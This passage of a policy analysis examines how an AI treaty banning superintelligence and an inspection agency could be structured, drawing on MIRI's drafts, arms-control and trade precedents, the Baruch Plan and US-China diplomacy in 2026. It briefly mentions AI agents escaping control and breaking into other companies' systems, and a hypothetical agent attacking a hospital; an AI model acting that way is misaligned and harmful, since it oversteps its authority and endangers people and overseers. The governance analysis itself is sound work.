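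India's test is therefore a good reason to delay an AI agency's promotional work until limits exist, but it gives little reason to delay its inspectors. Counting chips and testing ways to monitor them gives nobody a new capability. Sharing computing power and training engineers, as Belfield's agency would, is riskier if no limit is in place. But delaying that work would have only a limited effect, because companies already sell AI and the chips to run it in most of the world.

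### What MIRI's annotations say

MIRI's drafts put the ban and the agency in one text, but in the notes to both versions, MIRI expects governments to use several treaties. A footnote cites the nuclear precedent, in which the IAEA's Statute, the NPT and START came from separate negotiations, and START took nine years of intermittent talks.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, no verification agency exists yet for AI, "so our treaty must commit parties to creating one". This reason would no longer apply if governments founded an agency first, and the treaty could then assign tasks to it, as the NPT did with the IAEA.

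The annotations also say that a real treaty might leave out much of the detail, including the numerical thresholds. That would keep the text short and make the numbers easier to change. But if the treaty also left the terms of inspection for later, as the NPT did, some countries might put off agreeing to them for decades.

The November text models its Executive Council on "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, not the NPT. The IAEA's board would continue to exist if the NPT lapsed, whereas MIRI's Council would end with its treaty.

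### Framework conventions

Governments could use a framework convention, a middle option between one complete text and two unconnected ones. Villalobos and Maas examine such conventions in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. The initial treaty normally states the goals, commits its parties in general terms and creates a conference of the parties, with a secretariat, to negotiate later protocols that add the details.

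The time between a framework convention and the agreements that build on it varies widely. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts gases that damage the ozone layer, entered into force four months after its parent convention. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, and the Kyoto Protocol followed it after 11 years and the Paris Agreement after 22. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's warning that governments often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and that the protocols are therefore likely to be difficult too.

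Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable option for AI. Without one, they think the United States and its allies might make one treaty about model safety while China and a group of developing countries made another about sharing the benefits. A convention with vague duties could keep both groups in the same negotiations. To avoid a long wait, they recommend a hybrid that would contain firm prohibitions wherever governments already agree, let an institution start verifying them immediately, and list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

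The hybrid would work best on subjects that are already fairly easy. Governments that disagree about a training limit would leave it for a later protocol, and it could remain unsettled for decades. Countries can also choose which protocols to join. Most protocols are open only to parties to the convention, but joining the convention does not oblige a country to accept any of them.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by putting inspection in the convention and the ban in a protocol. Every country that accepted the ban would then already be subject to inspection. Countries that joined the convention but refused the ban would at least have declared their large chip clusters. This is close to the nuclear arrangement, except that no country could join the ban and postpone the inspection agreement.

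### Annexes and provisional application

Thresholds need a faster amendment procedure than the rest of a treaty. Many treaties put technical details in annexes that the parties can change without ratifying a new text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can recommend a change to the lists of controlled chemicals, and the change passes if no party objects within 90 days. If one objects, all the parties decide whether to adopt it.

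Even this can be slow. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed that October to add such agents to the treaty's lists. The parties agreed in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal.

The Montreal Protocol has a stronger rule, under which a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on gases it already controls for all member countries, including those that voted against. In June 1990 the parties replaced a planned 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying gases with a complete phase-out by 2000. The new limits became binding nine months later, in March 1991, without needing any parliament's approval.

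An AI treaty could give a similar power to its agency's governing council. Parliaments might object to handing over this control in advance, since a lower threshold could immediately stop a company's work. The treaty could reassure them by capping how far the council may lower a threshold in one year, though too tight a cap would prevent the council from lowering it as far as needed.

*Provisional application* lets a treaty take effect sooner, because governments agree to follow all or part of it before it formally binds them. Syria did this when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and the treaty became binding on Syria two weeks later.

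Provisional arrangements can last for decades. In 1948 a group of countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally while they waited for an International Trade Organization to be set up. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and the trade rules remained provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced them in 1995. If an AI treaty were applied provisionally, its parties could start registering chips on the day they sign. But a government can usually end provisional application by announcing that it no longer intends to join, so it is a weak basis for anything that rivals must rely on.

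### If the threshold must fall tenfold in six months

If researchers publish a method that trains the same model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold for a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP has to drop to 10²³ FLOP for the ban to keep its effect.

The inspectors' job changes as well. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need two years to reach the old limit at half their top speed. They could reach the new one in

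10²³ / (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 72 days. To restore the two-year margin, the agency would have to monitor clusters of just two H100s. Lowering the training limit without also extending the search would leave a large gap.

A single instrument is better for changing the training limit and the minimum size of monitored clusters together, provided that it gives one body power over both. The emergency power in MIRI's drafts would let the Director-General change both on the same day. If parties then had 120 days to find the smaller clusters, as the draft allows for the original search, they would finish within six months. In the November version, however, the United States or China could veto the change.

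Two instruments on the nuclear model would almost certainly miss the deadline. After the parties to the ban changed the limit, the agency would have to renegotiate its inspection rights country by country. The IAEA began doing this with the Additional Protocol in 1997 and still has not finished.

Drafters could avoid the delay by having the ban refer to whatever limit the agency publishes. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea similarly requires countries to hold their ships to pollution standards set by a separate body, the International Maritime Organization. Each inspection agreement would also need a clause extending it automatically to smaller clusters. With both provisions, two instruments could be updated about as quickly as one.

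### If a major party withdraws

If China or the United States gave notice of withdrawal, MIRI's November text would work badly, because the country that stayed would alone control the budget, the inspections and any amendment. Other countries would have to decide whether to remain in an organisation that a single great power runs.

The ISIA version would be sturdier, because its Council would still have 14 members. But it bases contributions on the UN scale, under which the United States and China each pay about a fifth, so if the agency lost either country's contribution, it would have to cut its work or find the money elsewhere.

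If the treaty and the agency were separate instruments, a country that left the treaty could remain in the agency. It would keep its seat and go on paying, and its officials would still meet the inspectors, which would make it easier for the country to rejoin the treaty. But the agency could no longer inspect its data centres if, as with the NPT, its inspection agreement ended when it left the treaty.

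The inspection agreement would have to be independent of the ban. Some IAEA agreements already work this way, covering a particular imported reactor and its fuel for as long as they are in use. An AI agency could attach inspection rights to each chip when it leaves the factory, and those rights would last until the chip was destroyed. With agreements like this, two instruments are clearly better than one. A government could still break the agreement and expel the inspectors, but other governments would know at once that something was wrong.

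This would also ease a disagreement about how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. MIRI asks for 12 months, to protect the countries that stay. Finke recommends four, so that a party could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, and a party bound for much longer could lose its lead before it was free to respond. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites, but it would be much less dangerous if inspectors could stay after the country had left.

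### If a non-party asks for inspection

A government might reject the ban but want to prove that a suspicious building is only a weather-forecasting centre, especially if other countries were threatening to bomb it. Like the IAEA, a separate agency could accept that government's invitation to inspect.

The chemical treaty offers no such route. In March 2013, Syria, which had not yet joined the treaty, asked the United Nations to investigate an alleged chemical attack near Aleppo. The OPCW could not act on its own authority, so it lent inspectors to a UN mission. The UN and Syria argued for months over which incidents the mission could examine. It reached Damascus only in August, about five months after the request, which is long enough for an AI project to finish a large training run.

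MIRI's single text also makes it hard to inspect non-parties, because it allows only parties to operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. A non-party that invited inspectors to a large cluster would be asking them to certify something it should not have under the treaty. The special arrangement that Scher and colleagues suggest for Taiwan may work for a government that accepts the ban but cannot easily sign it. It does not help a government that rejects the ban.

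Two instruments therefore handle this request better, though they let a government show inspectors a harmless site while hiding a dangerous one. The agency would have to state exactly which buildings and dates its finding covers. Chip exporters could also refuse to accept one clean site as proof of good behaviour and demand inspection of the whole country, as nuclear suppliers eventually did.

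## Would the United States and China agree to either?

In early December 2026, neither government was ready to accept a ban on advanced AI or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Both had agreed to talks, a way to contact each other after an AI incident, and a general promise to keep humans in control of weapons.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology, with a meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superintelligence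 that a treaty would ban. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two steps but called the subject artificial intelligence.

Neither step limits what a government may build or lets anyone check what it builds. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American hospital, Chinese officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. But nothing announced so far would require them to report the escape or hand over the company's records.

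The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar hotline in June 1963. They waited until 1971 to add a duty to warn each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The hotline never included inspections.

On 29 September, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported a Chinese spokesperson's offer to keep talking. But within a week of Xi's departure, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Earlier in September he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

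Trump turned to American companies instead. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it provides for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board. The companies also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, finds nothing in it that legally compels the companies to act. China would also learn little from the outside reviews unless someone published the results.

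Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the American account, they agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The statement extends a principle from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

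| Step | Ban | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear principle, November 2024 | None on building AI; a rule about its use | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None on building AI; a promise about hacking | Voluntary audits of American companies |
| Shenzhen statement, November 2026 | None on building AI; a rule about its use | None |

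A rule about use is much easier to accept than a ban on development. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the two as different kinds of arms control, and under the Shenzhen statement both armies can keep building whatever they like. The two countries may not even mean the same thing by the statement. Before the summit, a Fudan University expert named Jiang warned in The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) that, without a shared definition of "meaningful human control", they could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

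### Positions on international institutions

China has been much more open than the United States to an international AI body. In October 2023 it supported talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. The announcement described a body that would coordinate policies and technical standards and spread access to AI, not one that would inspect data centres.

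NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects rules proposed by China to hurt the United States more than China, because China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and avoiding their burdens. American officials have been just as dismissive. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

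One partial exception came the day before Kratsios spoke, when Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The system would use AI to look for biological weapons, but it would not let anyone inspect American AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more in November 2026, when he urged governments to draw up, within a year, a framework for dealing with the dangers of AI that would include countries from all over the world, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Such a framework could contain a ban, an agency, or only general principles. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it. Singapore has already proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

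### Do rivals limit a technology only when they are equal?

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks an agreement is unlikely given the historical record. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he claims that two rivals have limited a strategic capability only when they were evenly matched overall, or when one had decided it could not win. Neither condition holds for AI, because American companies are six to twelve months ahead and China still believes it can overtake them.

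Many American-Soviet treaties fit this rule. SALT II, START and New START set the same limits for both sides. But the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles was lopsided. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. According to McGuire, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

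But the rule is so flexible that few cases could contradict it. SALT I, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missiles than the United States, and McGuire counts this as parity because the United States could put more warheads on each of its own. An analyst can nearly always find some other weapon that offsets the inequality in a treaty, or else argue that the weaker side had given up.

The 1963 test ban still fits badly. McGuire includes it because it set identical limits on two sides that had already tested a great deal. Yet the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The Soviet government had not given up either, and it caught up during the 1970s. So two very unequal rivals did restrict a strategic technology. It helped that the treaty still allowed underground tests, and so did not stop the weaker side from catching up.

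A narrower version of McGuire's claim is much more convincing, namely that a country will not accept a treaty that keeps it in second place while it still hopes to win. This is a reason to expect China to reject a low cap on training, which would keep it behind the United States, but not to expect either country to reject a rule that leaves both free to compete, such as a duty to keep dangerous models secure.

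### The naval treaty of 1922 and the NPT

The Washington Naval Treaty is a better test because its limits were openly unequal. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American limit, and Britain accepted equality with the United States after having the world's strongest navy for more than a century.

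Japan's reasons mostly support McGuire. The navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, believed Japan would lose a building race with the United States. Japan asked for 70 per cent, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters.

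Britain's case is harder for McGuire to explain, because Britain gave up its lead. But it was deep in debt after the First World War, could not have outbuilt the United States, and did not expect to fight it. The United States has no comparable reason to accept equality with China in AI.

The naval treaty worked without inspectors because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. But it also moved the competition into cruisers, because it limited their size and not their number. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. China might accept an unequal limit on AI chips under similar terms, if the United States also gave up something that threatened China. But chips are easier to hide than battleships, and limiting them could move the competition into better algorithms, as the naval treaty moved it into cruisers.

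The NPT is a weaker counterexample. It is plainly unequal, but most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons were not racing against the five that kept them, and many had a superpower's protection. The two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, gave up almost nothing. The NPT is a precedent for a different bargain, in which the United States and China would together keep dangerous AI from everyone else while still competing with each other.

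### Should Washington widen its lead first?

McGuire recommends "maximum pressure" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The United States would tighten its export controls until its lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then accept a deal to restrain the United States. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic also asked for tighter controls in July 2026.

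Widening an eight-month gap to 18 months would take ten months even if Chinese progress stopped completely. If Chinese developers kept moving at half the speed at which American ones had made the same progress, it would take 20 months, and reaching a 24-month gap would take 32. McGuire's own case for an eventual agreement begins with warnings from AI companies that humans could soon lose control of advanced models. If those warnings are right, the negotiations might start too late.

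A wider lead could also make the United States less willing to sign. To use invented figures, say each government values winning the race at 10, coming second at 0, a halt at 4 and a loss of control at −100. Let w be the chance that it wins if nobody loses control, and p the chance that the race ends in a loss of control. Racing is then worth 10w(1 − p) − 100p, so the government should prefer a halt if

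p > (10w − 4) / (10w + 100)

If each government thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each should prefer a halt once p is above about 2.8 per cent. If the American lead grows until both agree that the United States has a 90 per cent chance and China 10 per cent, China should accept a halt even if it sees no danger, but the United States should refuse until p reaches 4.6 per cent. The Americans might value a halt more if it preserved their lead, but China would then value it less.

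Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States instead threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both countries. This seems a better use of American pressure, because it offers China something in return for signing.

Either kind of pressure could harden Chinese suspicions. Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays Chinese experts' view that both sides of the American debate about slowing AI want to hold China back. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in such disputes, but the complaint is not new. McGuire writes that the United States sent technical experts to the two governments' first AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about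 chip controls. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* gives a more favorable account of the meeting, crediting it with identifying risks that needed more work.

### The sceptical case

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that the United States and China cannot reach even a narrow agreement to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Both countries would have to see the same danger and agree that it needed a joint response, but Lewis thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. The talks would also have to involve few participants, because each new one makes agreement harder. Lewis therefore considers the United Nations the wrong place to begin.

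Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. If Chinese developers trained good models with less computation, as DeepSeek did, China could similarly propose a compute limit that stopped only the largest American training runs.

Biological equipment is hard to inspect because so much of it has ordinary uses, and earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan by mistake, after satellite pictures and soil samples seemed to show weapons work. It would be equally unwise to act against a suspicious data centre on remote evidence alone.

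Lewis is less persuasive in playing down the danger. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and wrongly claims that nobody has used them apart from two small attacks. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The risk of infecting their own side deters governments, but it may not deter a terrorist group.

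Since Lewis wrote, the September summit has shown that China will at least discuss AI risks with the United States, but not that it will accept limits. McGuire says China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. But China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and admits that treaty's inspectors. It may accept inspection more readily when many countries are under the same rules.

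### Could shared fear be enough?

The country that leads in AI wants to keep its lead because AI has strategic value. An AI that nobody could control would have no strategic value, since it would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rival. With the invented figures above, even a government certain of winning should prefer a halt if it thought the chance of losing control was above 5.5 per cent. Above that level, it would no longer matter whether the two countries were equal.

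Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison write in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that American and Soviet leaders came to see avoiding nuclear war as a basic duty because their own countries would be its first victims. McGuire's account of the 1963 agreements supports this. He writes that American-Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within nine months. The Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads than the United States, so on McGuire's account fear did more than parity to produce the first agreements.

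There are signs of fear on both sides. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control. In the United States, 55 per cent of people in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be good. That month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace after AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

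But the two governments are not yet frightened enough to stop. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. The incidents of 2026 led to a communication channel and a voluntary accord. A worse incident might lead to more, though McGuire is right that waiting for a disaster is a gamble. Even frightened governments would need inspections, since a government that is afraid of AI may be just as afraid that its rival will cheat.

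### Which is politically nearer?

The nearest step is a stronger channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could list the incidents that each must report, set a deadline of perhaps 24 hours, and let technical staff compare what happened. This would treat both countries equally, leave China free to catch up and require no international organisation. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) likewise argues that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes that the two countries define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

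The United States and China may also be able to make some progress on military AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on AI or nuclear weapons separately. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay useful for years. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

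An international agency is further off. China would probably join one that set standards and shared technology, but the United States would probably refuse. Both countries would resist one that could inspect their leading companies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles in 1972 and relied on their own satellites to count each other's. They did not accept intrusive inspections under a major arms control treaty until 1987.

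AI negotiators cannot easily copy that order, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. A ban on training would need inspectors almost from the start. The United States and China would therefore have to accept the limit and the inspections together, which makes the ban the most distant of the three. A modest agency could come first, but until the two governments agreed on limits, it would mostly exchange information, compare tests and inspect countries that had less to hide.

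## Should both come from one founding process?

"One founding process" for an AI treaty and an AI agency could mean one conference that writes both texts, one package that each state must accept whole, or one date on which both take effect. The two texts can share any one of these without the others. The number of documents matters little in law. Villalobos and Maas point out that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, several related instruments can make up one treaty.

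Governments have combined law of the sea treaties in different ways. In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted four conventions, which took effect at different times between 1962 and 1966, and each state could choose which to ratify. In 1982 governments adopted a single large convention, but several industrial countries rejected its rules on seabed mining. Separate talks revised those rules in an agreement of July 1994. Since then, any state that ratifies the convention also accepts the agreement. Governments began applying the agreement provisionally on the day the convention took effect, so the two texts started together as a package even though they were written twelve years apart.

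| Texts | One conference? | Must a state accept both or all? | Same starting date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sea conventions, 1958 | Yes | No | No |
| Sea convention, 1982, and seabed agreement, 1994 | No | Yes, if it joins the convention after July 1994 | Yes, provisionally |
| World trade agreements, 1994 | Yes | Yes, with a few exceptions | Yes |
| IAEA Statute and NPT | No | No | No |

At a shared conference, negotiators could trade a concession on inspection for one on chips. If countries had to accept the treaty and the agency as a package, none could join the agency for its benefits while refusing the ban. If both took effect on the same date, no company would have to obey a limit before anyone could check its rivals. Governments that set up the agency first can still get these last two benefits by adding two clauses to the treaty. One would open the treaty only to members of the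 agency, and the other would delay the ban until inspectors had access in the United States and China.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a single treaty that would both prohibit atomic bombs and create an agency to enforce the prohibition. The UN General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out controls. To prepare the American position, the State Department consulted a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In their March 1946 report, they concluded that inspecting national nuclear programmes would not be enough and proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research.

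International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could refine uranium, any other refinery would in itself be a breach, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a weapons project. Its plants would be spread among many countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

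President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before doing so. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift punishment of violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left too little time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

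Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His plan, as described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), would have banned atomic weapons at once and required countries to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. One UN committee would have organised the exchange of scientific information, and another would have monitored compliance. The Security Council veto would have stayed, and each country would have set penalties in its own law.

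The two governments were therefore arguing over whether the ban or the agency should come first, even though each proposed to create both by agreement at the United Nations. A single treaty did not settle the question, because they still had to agree on a timetable. Baruch's first step was a survey of uranium, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through, having lost almost nothing. An AI treaty would raise the same suspicion if China had to register its chips a year before the United States accepted a limit on training.

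The Soviet position moved slightly that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in October a scientific adviser warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council's system, where the veto applied.

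At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947, and the talks continued without result until November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August.

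### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who wants a similar plan for AI, blames the veto. In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, he argues that a negotiation should aim for the great powers' approval, not start from it. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* offers some contemporary support for the view that the veto was an obstacle, reporting that delegates privately called Baruch's attack on the veto "unrealistic".

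Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several other reasons. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had been growing more suspicious of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also think the veto was probably worthless in practice, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been war. They caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

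American diplomacy was partly to blame. Wu criticises the United States for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Oppenheimer, who thought the Americans should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of working through UN bodies with little diplomatic power. But Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a Soviet bomb, in which case better diplomacy would not have saved the plan either.

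The vote of December 1946 is the best evidence against Guerreschi's explanation, because it shows that changing the voting rules can stop a government from blocking a text without making that government obey it. No country had a veto in the commission, and Baruch's proposals passed with no votes against. But a treaty among the ten supporters would still have left the Soviet Union free to build a bomb, and the United States would hardly have disarmed under those conditions.

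### Guerreschi's constituent assembly for AI

Guerreschi's alternative is an *open intergovernmental constituent assembly*, a conference with a mandate to found new institutions by majority vote. Guerreschi set out the steps in 2024 in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*. A coalition of campaign groups would first persuade as few as seven states from different parts of the world to agree on a mandate and on rules for electing the assembly. All other states could then join, but the United States and China could do so only together.

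The assembly would create an international AI safety institute and a Global Public Interest AI Lab, which governments and private investors would own jointly. States and companies that joined early would get a larger share of the economic benefits. Guerreschi puts the cost at $15 billion or more. The lab would concentrate on AI that people can control, but it would also do sizeable research on safe superintelligence. This research would conflict with a treaty that forbids everyone to build superintelligence, so the assembly would have to decide whether to exempt its own lab.

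Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes, at least until poorer ones had caught up in literacy and internet access. For example, if each country's share of the votes were the average of its shares of world population and world economic output, the United States would have about 15 per cent and China about 17 per cent. The other countries could outvote them both by simple majority. Even if decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, their combined 32 per cent would fall just short of the third needed to block a decision.

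The United States could block a decision alone only if the assembly required a majority of more than about 85 per cent. The International Monetary Fund sets such a threshold for its most important decisions, and the United States holds about 16 per cent of the votes there. But any other group of countries with 15 per cent could then block decisions too. Weighted voting therefore cannot fully protect the two leading AI powers without bringing back much of the obstruction that Guerreschi wants to avoid. Requiring both powers to join together makes sense, since neither would want to be bound alone, but it also lets either of them keep the other out.

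### The American and Swiss precedents

*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) cites the founding of the American and Swiss federations as proof that the method works. Delegates from five American states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia the following summer. The existing rules required all thirteen states to approve any amendment. The convention avoided this by having the new constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that ratified.

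This founding process did get around a veto. However, as Guerreschi's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* acknowledges, the states were already united under the Articles of Confederation of 1781. They shared a congress and debts, and had just fought a war on the same side. They could also put pressure on a state that stayed out. Rhode Island sent nobody to Philadelphia and ratified only in May 1790, days after the US Senate voted to cut off its trade.

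The Swiss case is even less encouraging. The cantons had been joined in a confederation since 1815, and in November 1847 the majority defeated a breakaway alliance of seven Catholic cantons in a short civil war. A committee drafted the federal constitution the following spring, and several cantons that voted against it had to accept it anyway. Nobody could impose an AI treaty on the United States or China in that way.

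Guerreschi has since changed strategy, writing early in 2026 that even a perfect treaty among 100 nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it. Guerreschi's organisation, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, now holds private consultations in Washington on a treaty that those two countries would lead. The coalition has ten member organisations and spends about $7,500 a month, so the assembly remains a proposal with very little money or support.

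### Marrakesh, 1994: a package that worked

The most successful large package of treaties and institutions came from the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Negotiators began the round in 1986 under a rule that its results would form a *single undertaking*, in which no part was final until everything was. Ministers signed the results in Marrakesh, Morocco, in April 1994. The agreement that created the WTO is short. Its annexes contain the rules on goods, services, intellectual property and dispute settlement, and a country that joins must accept all of these. Four further agreements, on subjects such as civil aircraft and government procurement, were optional.

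The package let governments trade concessions on unrelated subjects. Developing countries accepted minimum standards for patents and copyright that many of them disliked. In return, rich countries promised to phase out their quotas on clothing and textiles over ten years and to cut support for their farmers. Governments would have had little to exchange at separate conferences on patents and textiles.

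The leading economies also pressed other countries to accept the whole package. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the 1947 trade agreement, so any country that refused the package would have lost its treaty rights in the two largest markets. Chip suppliers could put similar pressure on most countries other than China by selling only to those that accepted both the AI treaty and the agency.

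Progress was slow because any one subject could hold up the rest. The negotiators had planned to finish in 1990, but a dispute over farming broke up the meeting that December, and they needed three more years. Governments used the same rule in the next round of trade talks, which began at Doha in 2001, and never completed the full package. The WTO's founders also had more than 40 years of experience with the 1947 agreement and a working secretariat in Geneva to build on. Canada proposed the new organisation only in 1990, when the talks were already well advanced.

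### Rome, 1998: a court without the major powers

In 1998, about 160 states took part in the five-week conference in Rome that founded the International Criminal Court. The court's treaty, the Rome Statute, defines the crimes the court can try, sets up its institutions and gives it jurisdiction. States cannot attach reservations when they join. The United States asked for a vote at the end of the conference, and the text passed 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions. China, Israel and the United States said they had voted against it. The statute entered into force in July 2002, after 60 ratifications.

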